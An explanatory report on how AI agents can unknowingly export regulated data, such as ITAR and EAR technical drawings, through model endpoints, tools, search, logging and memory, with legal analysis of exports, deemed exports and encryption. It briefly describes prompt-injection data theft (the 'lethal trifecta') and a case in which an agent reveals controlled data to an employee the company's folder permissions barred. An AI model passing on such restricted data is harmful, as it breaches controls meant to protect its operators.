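# AI agents that unknowingly move regulated data across jurisdictions

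## How an AI agent sends data to other countries

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and acting on the results. A company might use one to read a folder of contracts and draft replies, or to find and fix the cause of a program's crashes. To do this, the agent has to send text and files to other machines, such as the server that runs the model, a search engine, a translation service, or sometimes a second agent. Many of those machines are in other countries. Others are in the company's own country, but foreign companies or staff run them.

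Companies may send most data wherever they like, but a law, an order or a government contract restricts the movement or disclosure of regulated data. Export controls cover technical information about weapons, aircraft and other sensitive goods. For national security reasons, a patent office can put a secrecy order on an invention, which forbids the inventor to disclose it. Some countries have localisation rules, which require companies to keep certain data, or a copy of it, within the country. Others, including the members of the European Union, have transfer restrictions, which let personal data leave only on stated conditions. Health records and defence contracts have their own rules.

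Lawmakers who wrote these rules mostly had in mind a person who decides to send something abroad, for example by posting a drawing or signing a contract with a foreign data processor. An AI agent can send the same data abroad without anyone having made that decision.

### The loop and the endpoint

A language model on its own takes in text or images and returns text. An agent is a language model that an ordinary program, called the host, runs in a loop. The host sends the model the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools with their descriptions. The model returns either an answer or a tool call, which is a request to other software containing whatever data the model has put in it. The host passes the call to that software, adds the result to the earlier text and sends it all back to the model. The loop repeats until the model returns a final answer.

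The host usually resends the whole working text at every step. If the first step put a drawing into that text, a task of twenty steps sends the drawing to the model twenty times. Providers often keep a processed copy for a while to avoid repeating computation, but this does not make the data more secret.

The server that runs the model is called the inference endpoint. For the strongest models, it nearly always belongs to the model's developer or a large cloud company, because developers do not give out copies. The endpoint needs unencrypted text to run the model. A model splits text into short pieces, replaces each piece with a list of numbers that reflects what it learned about that piece in training, and does calculations on those lists. Encrypted text looks like random noise, so the model could not process it this way. When a provider promises to encrypt data in transit and at rest, the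 promise therefore covers data being sent or stored, but not data being processed. Cryptographers have methods for computing on encrypted data, but these require too much computation for commercial services that run large models. Most tools, such as translation services, also need unencrypted text.

### Tools, and what their descriptions leave out

Most agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for offering tools to AI models. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released MCP in November 2024, and the major AI platforms had adopted it within a year, according to Bansal's *Building privacy-safe MCP servers*, an article for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and the host contains an MCP client that communicates with the server.

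The host can start an MCP server as a program on the same machine and exchange messages with it directly, or the client can reach a server running elsewhere over the web. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes both arrangements before measuring remote servers. "Local" refers only to where the server program runs, so a local server whose one tool forwards text to a web service still sends data off the premises, as a remote server does.

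The *Tools* page of the Model Context Protocol specification (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them by itself, based on the context and the user's request. For each tool, the server supplies a name, a description of the expected inputs and usually a description of what the tool does. The server can also add a title, icons, the output format and annotations. There is no standard field for the country in which the server runs or the company that operates it.

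Tool annotations come closest to showing where a tool sends data. They consist of a title and four yes-or-no hints about whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether a client can safely repeat a call, and whether the tool deals with an "open world" of outside entities (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). In the last hint, "outside" might mean outside the company's network or outside the user's own computer, depending on where the server runs. Clients must also distrust hints from untrusted servers, since a server can claim anything. An operator could declare a country in a private metadata field, but ordinary clients would not read it. Occasionally a tool takes a place as an input. The specification's own example of a database tool has a parameter for the region in which to run the query, and the model fills it in.

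The specification also recommends that a person be able to refuse any call and that the client show the inputs before sending them. A careful user would then see the text, but nothing requires the client to show where the text is going.

Messages on this route can be decrypted before they reach the server. When the Model Context Protocol's maintainers argued for changing the message format, they pointed out that load balancers, which distribute incoming traffic, had to decrypt and read an entire message to learn which tool it was for. The protocol's current version lets a server's developer have chosen inputs copied into the message's header, where such machines can find them quickly, but tells developers not to do this with sensitive inputs.

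### One request for quotations, hop by hop

A hop is one movement of data from one machine or organisation to another during a task. The destination is whatever receives the data at that hop. A full description of a destination states where it is, who operates it, who can read the data there and what its legal role is. The task below is an invented example made up of ordinary parts.

In this example, an aircraft parts supplier in Ohio needs quotations for a forged titanium bracket that holds an actuator on a military aircraft. US export control law covers the drawing, which gives the dimensions, tolerances, alloy and heat treatment. Some of the notes are in German because the part began as a German design. A buyer, who is a US citizen working in Ohio, asks the company's agent to read the drawing and prepare a request for quotations to three machine shops, all in the United States, and no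 one involved intends to send anything abroad.

The host program runs on the buyer's computer and fetches the drawing from the company's file server. That first hop stays in the building.

The drawing then goes to the inference endpoint as an image, together with the buyer's request and the company's instructions. The IT department chose the provider when it signed the contract, and may also have chosen a region if the provider offered the choice. In May 2026, Anthropic's setting allowed "us" or "global", according to *Beyond Training* (2026). But the provider's routing software picks the data centre for each request. On Bedrock, the service through which Amazon's cloud company, AWS, rents out models, a customer can restrict requests to a geography such as the US, the EU or Asia-Pacific, though prompts and outputs may leave the region the customer picked within it. If the customer selects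 the global option instead, AWS can process requests in supported commercial regions worldwide, according to its *Global cross-Region inference*. A developer at the parts supplier could select that option for speed by changing one line of a configuration file.

With the geographic option, AWS still stores the data only in the original region. So a manager who asks where the company's data is stored can get a correct, reassuring answer without learning where the model processed the drawing.

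Data can also leave a region when the local data centres are busy. When its European data centres are busy, Microsoft may run the models behind its Copilot assistant in the United States, Canada or Australia for customers in the EU and the European Free Trade Association. Administrators can turn off this "flex routing", which is on by default for eligible customers who signed up after 25 March 2026. Stored data stays in Europe, apart from a limited amount of pseudonymised data. An administrator who never opened the settings page would have no particular reason to suspect that a summary of a personnel file might be generated in Australia.

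Because the drawing is an image, it may go through a different endpoint from the emails. *From Naive RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (2026) describes a regulatory compliance system whose main provider's image-reading endpoint did not meet Canadian residency requirements. The system's builders used that provider's model for the rest of the work, but sent images to a weaker model hosted in Canada and passed its findings back as text. The parts supplier may have checked the endpoint that processes its emails but not the one that processes its drawings.

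The model next has to translate the German notes. It could do this itself, but it selects a translation tool with an aviation glossary that one of the engineers installed. The call to the tool contains the notes, including the sequence of heat treatments and the tolerance on the bore. The engineer chose the destination months ago by picking the tool from a public directory, and the model decided to use the tool today and what to send.

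The engineer might have struggled to find out where the server was. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) examines what an operator can learn about a remote MCP server before connecting. The two directories in the study give a description, some tags, the connection type, a version number and the directory's name. Connecting may not reveal much more. Of the 76 servers Sohail could reach, in data from June 2025, 63 required credentials before listing their tools. The network address is a poor guide too, because 65 of the 76 answered from the network of Cloudflare, a company that relays and hosts traffic from data centres in many countries. In those cases, the address identifies Cloudflare but not where the translation happens or whose staff maintain the server. The study measured concentration, not location, and 150 of its 179 addresses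 came from one commercial directory, so the Cloudflare share may not hold for servers in general.

The translation server may also rely mostly on another company's service. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 remote MCP servers in depth and found that 81 connected to outside platforms on the user's behalf. All 119 use OAuth, the standard way to let one service act for a user on another, and the researchers had excluded the many servers they could not test, so the proportion is weak evidence about simple tools like a translator. Still, such onward connections are common enough. The translation company can choose to list its subcontractors, but the Ohio supplier learns of them only if it asks or reads the terms.

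The agent then searches the web for realistic delivery times. It writes the query itself, perhaps "lead time closed-die Ti-6Al-4V forging military actuator bracket beta annealed". Few of those words are sensitive alone, but together they describe the part. Microsoft warns that data sent to the web search tools on its platform for building agents leaves the cloud's compliance and geographic boundary. Its standard data protection contract does not cover the versions that use Bing directly. Government customers who use the tools waive Microsoft's special commitments to them on data sovereignty and on selecting support staff by screening or citizenship. The tools also bypass a customer's private network, so even if a company had isolated everything else, its agents could still send data out through them until an administrator blocked them.

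ChatGPT does something similar. Its search function typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries for outside search providers and may follow up with more specific ones. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the rewriting may also draw on memories the user has saved. For business customers, OpenAI removes account and device identifiers before it sends a query to Bing. This protects the person who asked, but not the controlled information about the bracket, which is in the words of the query.

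For the inspection requirements, the main agent sends a brief, in which the model has summarised the drawing, to a sub-agent supplied by a software vendor. The sub-agent has its own model, endpoint and tools, all chosen by the vendor, so this one transfer may lead to a dozen more that the buyer never sees. The original drawing carried a printed notice that export controls apply. The summary may well leave out the notice, and then neither the sub-agent nor the people who run it have any sign that the text may be controlled.

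While the agent works, a logging service records prompts, tool calls and results so that the developers can trace faults. It may hold the most complete copy of the task anywhere outside the company. The developer who switched it on chose the destination and could have looked up its location, but the buyer has probably never heard of it. Some services also process the data. AWS, for example, offers one that grades agents' work by running their prompts and outputs through a model. AWS's *Cross region inference* explains that this service automatically picks the best region within the customer's geography, which may not be the region the data came from. Microsoft's agent service stores the message history and the tools' outputs.

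When the task ends, the agent saves a note about the bracket, the alloy, the tolerances and the three shops to its long-term memory. To make such notes searchable by meaning, software sends them to an embedding service, where another model turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. This model has its own inference endpoint, often with a different provider, and a software library's default settings may have determined which one. The note stays in memory, and when an engineer at the company's sales office in Toulouse asks the agent about titanium forgings six months later, it becomes part of the working text of the new task, even though nobody has opened the drawing since.

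Finally, the agent emails the request for quotations to the three American shops. This is the only transfer whose destination the buyer chose, and probably the only one that anyone in the office would describe as sending the drawing out.

### New exit points in a real deployment

A similar case has come up in consumer finance. In *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) describe agents they deployed to check the identity of applicants for a credit product in the United States. The earlier process combined fixed rules with manual review, handled about 100 cases a day and typically took two to three days per case. The agents settled roughly four in five cases on the same day.

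Even within a single jurisdiction, the agents also added two places from which customer data could leave that the old rules engine did not have. One was the retrieval store, a database from which the agents fetch documents relevant to a case, and the other was the inference endpoint. Guda and colleagues call the endpoint the hardest hop to constrain, because it receives whatever the agent sends and a third party frequently manages it, often in another jurisdiction. Before they could deploy the agents, they had to establish where each hop processed customer data and be able to prove it. Tracing a case afterwards was also hard, because at first nobody could match the logs of tool calls to the customer's case.

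They also write that data residency is "largely absent" from the published lists of threats to agents, which treat the model as a fixed computing resource and overlook that it runs at an endpoint with a location. They are practitioners describing one system of their own, and they base this judgement on reading, not a count. It still seems right, and the gap exists because security researchers study attackers. For example, the software developer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", which the Model Context Protocol's blog discusses at length, names three things that together let a thief steal data through an agent: access to private data, a way to communicate with the outside, and exposure to untrusted content in which the thief can hide instructions. The buyer's task in Ohio needs only the first two, and the drawing leaves the country with no thief involved and every component working as its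 makers intended.

### Machine, reader and operator

Three separate facts can bring a hop under a country's rules, so a lawyer needs a more precise description of each hop than "the data went abroad."

One factor is the location of the machines that process and store the data. The AWS example shows that they can be in different places.

Who can read the data also matters. A support engineer in Poland may have a login to a server in Virginia, and a foreign national may work at the logging company's office in Ohio. In its warning about web search, Microsoft rightly mentions data sovereignty and citizenship-based support as separate commitments, since a provider can keep one and break the other.

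The operator must also obey the courts and agencies of the countries where it is incorporated or does business, and they may order it to hand over data it holds in other countries. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, for instance, US authorities with a valid order can require American providers to produce data from servers abroad.

A server, the company that operates it, and the people who can read its data can easily be in different countries. For example, a company in Hong Kong might own a translation server in an Oregon data centre that staff in Manila maintain. An American user's data would then stay on a domestic server but be available to a foreign company and foreign staff. The reverse is true if an American firm keeps a server in Singapore that only its own staff in Texas can access. A server's network address gives at best a hint of its location, and no information about who operates it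 or who can read its data.

Internet scans for exposed MCP servers, though done for security research, bear on two of the facts. Bansal's IAPP article cites figures from the security company Knostic, whose researchers had found 1,862 MCP servers open to the public internet by mid-2025. All 119 servers they sampled accepted requests without authentication. According to Goldberg's original account, *Exposing the Unseen*, the researchers used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and asked each sampled server to list its tools but never called any. They had searched for servers that answered an unauthenticated greeting, which largely explains why all 119 accepted unauthenticated requests.

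Later scans are larger and less uniform. Zhou and colleagues confirmed 7,973 live remote servers, of which 40.55% exposed their tools without authentication. The scanning company Censys counted 12,520 reachable MCP services on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 by 6 May (*MCP Servers on the Internet*). Censys began scanning for them only on 24 April, so part of the increase comes from finding services that were already online.

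An unauthenticated server in Ohio can be read from anywhere, so its data can reach someone in another country. Zhou and colleagues found a customer database, meant for internal use, that would have given anyone more than 5,000 company records with names and addresses. Among the services Censys classified, 642 provide memory for agents. Many exposed servers are tests or toys, including most of those Zhou and colleagues examined, and the counts don't show how many hold regulated data.

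Censys found services in 56 countries. Of the 7,697 it could reach by network address alone, 3,057 were in the United States, 950 in China, 720 in Germany and 350 in Hong Kong. An engineer who picked one of these at random for the Ohio supplier would have had about a 60% chance of picking a foreign machine. Checking a server's location once is not enough, because a tool that disappears and comes back under a new address may be in another country. In *Exposed by Design* (2026), 193 of 464 servers that had answered one scan were unreachable about three days later.

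The kinds of rule attach to the three facts differently.

| Kind of rule | Where the machine is | Who can read the data | Which law binds the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control | Counts: sending technical information out of the country is an export | Counts even at home, if the reader is a foreign person | Counts mainly because a foreign company is itself a foreign person |
| Secrecy order | Secondary: a disclosure at home can breach the order too | Decisive | Secondary |
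| Localisation rule | Decisive | Usually secondary | Sometimes counts |
| Transfer restriction | Counts | Counts: access from abroad can be a transfer | Counts: officials' powers over the recipient affect whether safeguards suffice |
| Health care rules | Varies by country | Decisive: the reader needs a permitted role | Counts through the operator's contract |
| Defence contract rules | Often fixed by the contract | Often limited by nationality or clearance | Counts through the operator's approval |

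The first row matters most for the bracket. Under that row, the question arises if data reaches a machine abroad or if a foreign person in Ohio reads it.

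## Exports and deemed exports of technical information

Two sets of US regulations could cover the bracket drawing. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which apply to most civil goods, software and technology and to less sensitive military items. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which apply to the weapons, military aircraft and other articles on the US Munitions List, and to the information needed to make or use them. Anything only the State Department controls falls outside the EAR, according to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*.

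Which set of rules applies to the bracket depends on the aircraft. The Munitions List covers nearly all parts specially designed for a few aircraft, including the F-22 and F-35 fighters, and certain sensitive parts for others. Since 2013, most other military aircraft parts have been on the Commerce Department's list, in a group called the 600 series. A bracket for an F-35 would therefore come under the ITAR, and a similar one for an old transport plane under the EAR. The part's German origin makes little difference, because the EAR cover items in the United States wherever they came from. Emailing the German notes back to Munich would also be an export.

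The EAR call controlled know-how "technology", and the ITAR use the term "technical data". The ITAR definition, in *Technical data* on the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), begins with information "required for the design, development, production" and other work on a defence article. It clearly covers a drawing with tolerances and heat treatment, but not engineering principles that schools commonly teach.

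An export is a breach only if it needed a licence or other authorisation and did not have one. Under the EAR, whether an export needs a licence depends on the item and the country. Technology that is on no control list, which BIS calls EAR99, can go to most countries without a licence. Technology for producing a 600 series part needs one for every country except Canada, unless a licence exception applies. The ITAR require authorisation for nearly every export of technical data.

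### Transmission and release

Under the EAR, an export is an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner". The definition doesn't depend on the sender's purpose or on whether anyone abroad reads what was sent. If the translation tool runs in Frankfurt, the tool call carrying the German notes is an export even if the server translates the text and deletes it before anyone sees it. Boston College's *Key Definitions* lists cloud downloads, courier parcels and video calls as exports.

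A deemed export is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, so it can happen without anything crossing a border. Releasing object code, the compiled form that a machine runs, does not count. A company therefore makes a deemed export if its coding agent shows a foreign employee the source code of a controlled program, but not if the agent only runs the program for that employee.

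A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology, or when someone exchanges technology with a foreign person in speech or writing. A model is not a person, so a model in Virginia can process a controlled drawing without a release. But if a Polish engineer at the provider reads the drawing in a log while tracing a fault, that is a release and a deemed export to Poland.

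The ITAR definitions are similar, with two additions that matter for cloud services. Both involve access information, which covers items such as decryption keys, network access codes and passwords (Code of Federal Regulations, *Access information*, 2022). Under the ITAR, using access information to let a foreign person see unencrypted technical data is a release. So is using it to put technical data outside the United States into unencrypted form, whether or not anyone views the data. The ITAR also lists both as exports, according to CustomsMobile, a website that republishes customs regulations.

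### Who is foreign, and to which country the export goes

Under the deemed export rule, anyone in the United States is a foreign person except citizens, permanent residents and protected people such as refugees and those with asylum, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. An engineer on a work visa is therefore a foreign person, however long she has worked in the country. The ITAR use much the same definition. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022), which reorganises the ITAR's definitions, also covers companies that are neither incorporated nor organised to do business in the United States. A Delaware subsidiary of a Shenzhen company is therefore not formally a foreign person, but its parent company is, and many of the people who can read the subsidiary's servers may be too.

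The two sets of regulations differ more over which country a deemed export goes to. The EAR count only the recipient's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, which BIS says is, as a general policy, the one obtained last. The ITAR count every country where the recipient has ever held citizenship, plus any country of permanent residency.

Suppose an engineer was born in China, gave up her Chinese citizenship when she became Canadian, and now works in Ohio on a visa. If she reads a drawing covered by the EAR, her company has exported it to Canada and may well not need a licence. If the ITAR cover the drawing, the company has exported it to both Canada and China, and US policy is to refuse licences for China. The law firm WSGR reports that the State Department has proposed to stop counting past citizenship and consider only present ties, so a company has to check which version of the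 rule is in force.

Neither an agent nor the person who configures it can apply either test to a remote tool. The operator of a translation server might name its country if asked, but it is unlikely to list the past citizenships of its support staff, and under the ITAR a single past citizenship could decide whether the supplier needed a licence.

### Published information and fundamental research

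Neither agency controls published information, since controlling what anyone can read would be futile. Under the EAR, information is published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, and posting it on a public website is enough. The ITAR's equivalent category, the "public domain", is narrower and covers only information available through listed channels such as bookshops, public libraries and patents. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that the same information can therefore be uncontrolled under the EAR but controlled under the ITAR. eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles* confirms that information in the public domain needs no licence.

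The EAR exclude technology that arises from fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, if the researchers intend to publish the technology and have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. The ITAR exclusion is narrower because it covers only research at accredited US universities.

A university laboratory could let an agent send most of its results anywhere, because the research exclusion covers what the research produces. The exclusion does not cover inputs, so a sponsor's controlled drawing remains controlled when the laboratory uses it. An agent with both the results and the drawing in one working text would have to keep them separate. Neither exclusion applies to the Ohio supplier's drawing, which the supplier has never published and does not intend to publish. Its agent can freely send abroad the aviation standards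 and delivery times it finds on the open web, but not a summary that combines them with the bracket's tolerances.

### The encryption exclusion, condition by condition

BIS has excluded some encrypted data from the definition of export since 2016. The State Department's interim rule of December 2019, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations*, created a similar exclusion. Both exclusions apply to "sending, taking, or storing" data under certain conditions.

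The data must be unclassified, which a drawing on an ordinary office file server should be.

It must also have end-to-end encryption. The data must stay encrypted between the sender and the intended recipient, though each may handle it unencrypted inside a security boundary in its own country. No third party may have the means to decrypt it. Companies can easily fail this condition without noticing, because cloud services commonly encrypt stored files with keys that the service manages, which makes the service a third party that can decrypt them. A company meets the condition if it encrypts its drawings before uploading them and keeps the key.

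The encryption must be strong enough. The usual way to meet this condition is to use a cryptographic module that complies with FIPS 140-2, a US government standard, or its successors, and to manage keys as US government guidance describes. BIS also accepts other means that are at least as effective, and the State Department accepts any that are at least as strong as the 128-bit version of AES, a common encryption standard. Ordinary web traffic is usually encrypted this strongly, so transfers seldom fail this condition.

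Under the EAR, nobody may intentionally store the data in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. Under the ITAR, which have their own list of proscribed countries, nobody may intentionally store the data in a listed country or send it to a person there, and nobody may send it from one, even unintentionally. Data that only passes through a country over the internet does not count as stored there. The word "intentionally" helps a company whose provider copies an encrypted backup to Hong Kong without telling it.

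The ITAR also require the intended recipient to be the sender, a US person in the United States or someone authorised to receive the data, according to eCFR's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*.

Storage and transit can meet all these conditions. A supplier could keep encrypted drawings in an Irish data centre and let Irish staff move the files, because access to the encrypted form is not a release. The unencrypted data remains controlled, according to the National Law Review's account of the ITAR version, so the protection lasts only while the data stays encrypted.

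Inference is different because the model has to read the drawing. Suppose the supplier sends the encrypted drawing to a German company's endpoint in Frankfurt, where the company's software decrypts it. The supplier might argue that the German company is the intended recipient, so the drawing was encrypted all the way. This argument fails under the ITAR because a German company without authorisation cannot be the recipient. The EAR do not limit recipients in this way, so the argument might succeed for the transmission itself. But BIS also requires authorisation for any act that causes a release to a person whenever an export to that person would require it. Sending a drawing that the German company can read is a written exchange of technology with a foreign person, which counts as a release, so the supplier still needs the licence.

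The same reasoning applies to nearly every tool in the task, including the translator, the search engine and the sub-agent.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing might narrow the gap. The processor keeps a program's memory encrypted and decrypts it only inside the chip, in an area the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Before handing over a decryption key, the customer can check a signed report from the chip that identifies the program it is running. Some chips that run large models support this, so a provider could process the drawing while its staff saw only encrypted data.

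One argument for treating such a service as end-to-end encryption is that the sender and the recipient may be the same person. The supplier would send the drawing to a sealed program that only the supplier can unlock and get the answer back encrypted, and no third party would ever hold a usable key.

The wording of the EAR exclusion raises two objections to relying on it for confidential computing abroad. It covers sending, taking and storing data but does not mention processing. It also requires the data to stay encrypted on the way, and the data is unencrypted inside the chip. A supplier that wants to rely on the exclusion should first ask BIS for an advisory opinion. Under the ITAR, a supplier almost certainly cannot rely on confidential computing abroad, because using a key to decrypt technical data outside the United States is a release even if nobody can see the result.

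The technique is more useful within the United States. Sending the drawing to an American provider's data centre in Virginia is not an export, so the supplier needs no exclusion. One of the provider's foreign employees could still read the drawing, but a sealed chip greatly reduces that risk. The chip does not protect text that the agent sends to outside tools such as the translation server, which may lack similar safeguards.

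### Which hops in the Ohio task are exports

The table assumes that the drawing is controlled technology for which the supplier has no licence.

| Hop | Export or deemed export? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing, from the file server to the buyer's computer | No | Both machines are in Ohio and the buyer is a US citizen |
| Drawing, to an American provider's endpoint with a US-only setting | No, unless a foreign employee reads it | Who at the provider can open prompts and logs |
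| Drawing, to the same provider with the global setting | Yes, whenever the request runs abroad | The provider's routing software, request by request |
| German notes, to the translation server | Yes, if the server is abroad or its operator is a foreign company | Facts that the tool's description leaves out |
| Query, to the search provider | Perhaps | Whether its words amount to technical data, and where they go |
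| Brief, to the vendor's sub-agent | Depends on every hop behind it | The vendor's choice of endpoint and tools |
| Prompts and results, to the logging service | Yes, if it stores them readably abroad or foreign staff read them | The region and the support team |
| Note, to the embedding service | The same as for the inference endpoint | A default in a software library |
| Note, from memory to the engineer in Toulouse | Yes, to France | The engineer's location |
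| Request for quotations, to three American shops | Usually no | Where each shop keeps its email, and who reads it |

The search query is the hardest to classify. A specialist might conclude that no one could make the bracket from so few words, and that the query is closer to a general description than to technical data. That conclusion would be harder to defend if the query included the tolerance on the bore. The model writes a new query each time, so the supplier cannot rely on a single classification.

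Mail services generally encrypt messages between servers but can read them on the servers themselves, so the emailed attachment does not have end-to-end encryption. If one of the shops uses a mail provider that stores its email in Canada, the drawing has left the country, even though nobody in Ohio chose to send it there.

If the translation company is German and passes the notes to a subcontractor in Vietnam, the transfer is a reexport under the EAR and needs its own authorisation. A company abroad makes a deemed reexport when it releases technology to an employee from a third country. The EAR relax the rules on deemed reexports for some employees, but only if the foreign company was itself authorised to have the technology. An Ohio supplier that did not know of the export will not have arranged that authorisation.

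### Access that nobody uses

Suppose an American provider stores the supplier's drawing on a server in Virginia for a year. One of the server's administrators is a Brazilian citizen whose login opens every stored prompt, but the administrator never looks at the drawing.

No release has taken place, because both definitions require an inspection that reveals something or an exchange that conveys it. In the preamble to *International Traffic in Arms*, the 2016 rule that created the ITAR definition of release, the State Department confirmed that theoretical or potential access is not a release, though actual access is. This distinction makes ordinary cloud services usable for controlled data. Without it, any American cloud provider with a foreign administrator who could open customers' files would be exporting those files continuously.

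But handing over the login may need authorisation even if the administrator never uses it. Under the ITAR, a company needs authorisation to give a foreign person access information that can enable that person to see unencrypted technical data. The EAR require it only where the company knows that doing so would result in an unauthorised release. So if a drawing is controlled under the EAR, a provider that reasonably expects its administrator not to open customer files probably doesn't need authorisation to give him the password. If the drawing is controlled under the ITAR, giving him the password without authorisation could be a breach even when the provider has that expectation.

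The supplier also has to be able to prove this distinction. If the provider keeps no record of who opened which files, the supplier cannot show that the administrator did not open them, and may not find out if he did.

The case for a deemed export is stronger when the operator itself is foreign, like the Hong Kong company with a translation server in Oregon. The EAR definition of a deemed export covers "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology to a foreign person, which includes the Hong Kong company. The company could argue that its server handled the notes automatically and that no employee saw them. But the supplier, as its customer, still gave the notes to a foreign person, which looks much more like a transfer than the administrator's unused login does.

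### Americans abroad and foreigners at home

Even if only the American firm's own staff in Texas, all US citizens, can access its server in Singapore, sending the drawing there is a transmission out of the United States. Both sets of regulations exempt transfers among US persons within one foreign country, but that exemption does not cover a transfer from Ohio to Singapore.

If the server only stores the drawing and the firm keeps the key, the encryption exclusion applies. If the server runs a model on the drawing, the ITAR and the EAR treat the case differently. Under the ITAR, decrypting the drawing in Singapore is a release, and the firm needs a licence or an exemption. One exemption covers some technical data sent to US persons abroad under security conditions, though it suits an engineer on a business trip better than a permanent data centre. Under the EAR, the firm has a respectable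 argument that nothing controlled has happened, because it sent the encrypted data to itself, decrypted it inside its own boundary, and no foreign person saw it. The argument depends on treating a Singapore server room as the firm's "in-country security boundary", which is far from certain when the firm and its staff are in Texas.

An agent can also cause an export without a foreign server. Suppose the Ohio supplier hires an Indian engineer on a work visa to design test rigs, and its IT department bars her from the folder of controlled drawings. She asks the company's agent which alloy and heat treatment the company used for its last forged actuator bracket. The agent answers, either because its account can read the whole file server or because it finds the note in its own memory. By giving her the technology in writing, the company has made a deemed export to India, even though she never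 opened a file and the folder restrictions worked as intended.

AI companies face this risk on a larger scale. Just Security notes that foreign nationals are a substantial part of their technical staff, and that internal models may be more capable than public ones and have fewer safeguards. The article recommends technology control plans, which defence companies and universities already use. These combine staff screening, logging, training and audits. Such a plan at the Ohio supplier would need to cover what the agent can read on an employee's behalf as well as what she can open herself.

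### Controlled data that the model writes itself

In the engineer's case, the agent passed on a fact from the company's files, but a model might also produce controlled information that no one gave it. Neither the ITAR nor the EAR definition depends on where information came from, so a description of how to make a missile part can be technical data whether an engineer or a model wrote it.

Researchers at the Law Reform Institute tested whether AI models can produce controlled technical data, and they describe the work in the Just Security article. They asked publicly available models from four leading American developers about several categories of article on the Munitions List. The questions were plain and used no jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. An expert who had once analysed for the State Department whether items fell under the ITAR helped judge the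 answers. Every model produced information that would probably qualify as controlled technical data in at least one category.

The researchers call this a proof of concept. They did not build anything from the answers, so they cannot say whether the instructions would work. They withheld the categories to avoid giving others a guide, and the article does not say how many questions they asked or how many answers failed. "At least one category" could mean one answer in three or one in three hundred. The article also does not compare the answers with what a short library search would find, and information already in the public domain is not controlled. The finding is good evidence that models can produce such material, but little evidence of how often they do. Developers have since released stronger models, so it probably understates what a determined user could get now.

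Just Security gives three reasons why the exclusions for public information may not cover such answers. A model can combine scattered facts into something that no one has published. Some of its training material may meet the EAR's standard for published information but not the ITAR's. And a reply to one user is not a publication. This last reason is weaker, because information that was already public stays public when a model repeats it to one person. Combinations are harder to judge. If every fact in an answer is on some website but the working design is not, the answer may be new technical data, and it can take a specialist hours to decide whether it is.

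An agent may also export controlled information that it generates itself. If the engineer in Toulouse asks the Ohio company's agent to improve the bracket and the model works out a better heat treatment, the answer may be controlled even though the supplier's files contain nothing like it. It is unsettled who the exporter is in such a case, but the researchers argue that it is usually the company that deployed the model.

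### The June 2026 order and the November 2026 rule

In June 2026, US officials ordered Anthropic to limit foreign access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended them (DiMolfetta, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order*, 13 June 2026). By 1 July the government was preparing to lift the controls, and each model was expected to return to its users with the Commerce Department's permission (Kelley and DiMolfetta, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, 2026).

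The Commerce Department's role suggests that the order was based on the EAR, under which BIS can notify a single company that it needs a licence for a particular item or customer. A general control on models is a less likely basis, because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the January 2025 rule that created a classification for the weights of advanced models (the numbers that a model learns in training).

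The order also fits poorly with BIS's older view of remote access. BIS had long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export, provided they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. The law firm Wiley describes this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under that view, a French customer who gets a recipe from a model in Virginia has not received an export, but one who gets a controlled heat-treatment process has.

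The order governed who could use the models, not the text users sent to them, but it could still have caused regulated data to move. Many agents switch to another provider's model when their usual one stops responding, and they send it their working text. If a company had checked only where its first provider processed data, its agent could have sent drawings to a second provider's endpoint that nobody had checked.

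In November, BIS issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that covers chips rather than technical drawings. It took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips abroad if they know that a data centre will use them to supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered, or with a parent company headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' combined speed. Linked data centres count as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for qualifying American companies.

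BIS's summary of the November rule describes no change to the definitions of export, deemed export or release, or to the encryption exclusion. BIS does list part 734 of the EAR, which contains the definitions of export and release, among the parts it amended, but that amendment follows from the repeal of the January 2025 *AI Diffusion Rule*. That rule had changed part 734 only in the section on foreign-made products, where it revised a paragraph on advanced chips and added one on model weights. Morrison Foerster reports that the weights classification is gone but the chip paragraph keeps its worldwide reach.

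The rule regulates the supply of chips, and through them the computing power that a data centre sells to certain companies. It does not make the text that a customer sends to a model a controlled item. A data centre operator must now find out more about who owns its customers, but the Ohio supplier's duties have not changed. If the supplier's agent sends the bracket drawing to a model in Singapore, that is an export whether or not the chips there needed a licence.

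## Patent secrecy orders and foreign filing licences

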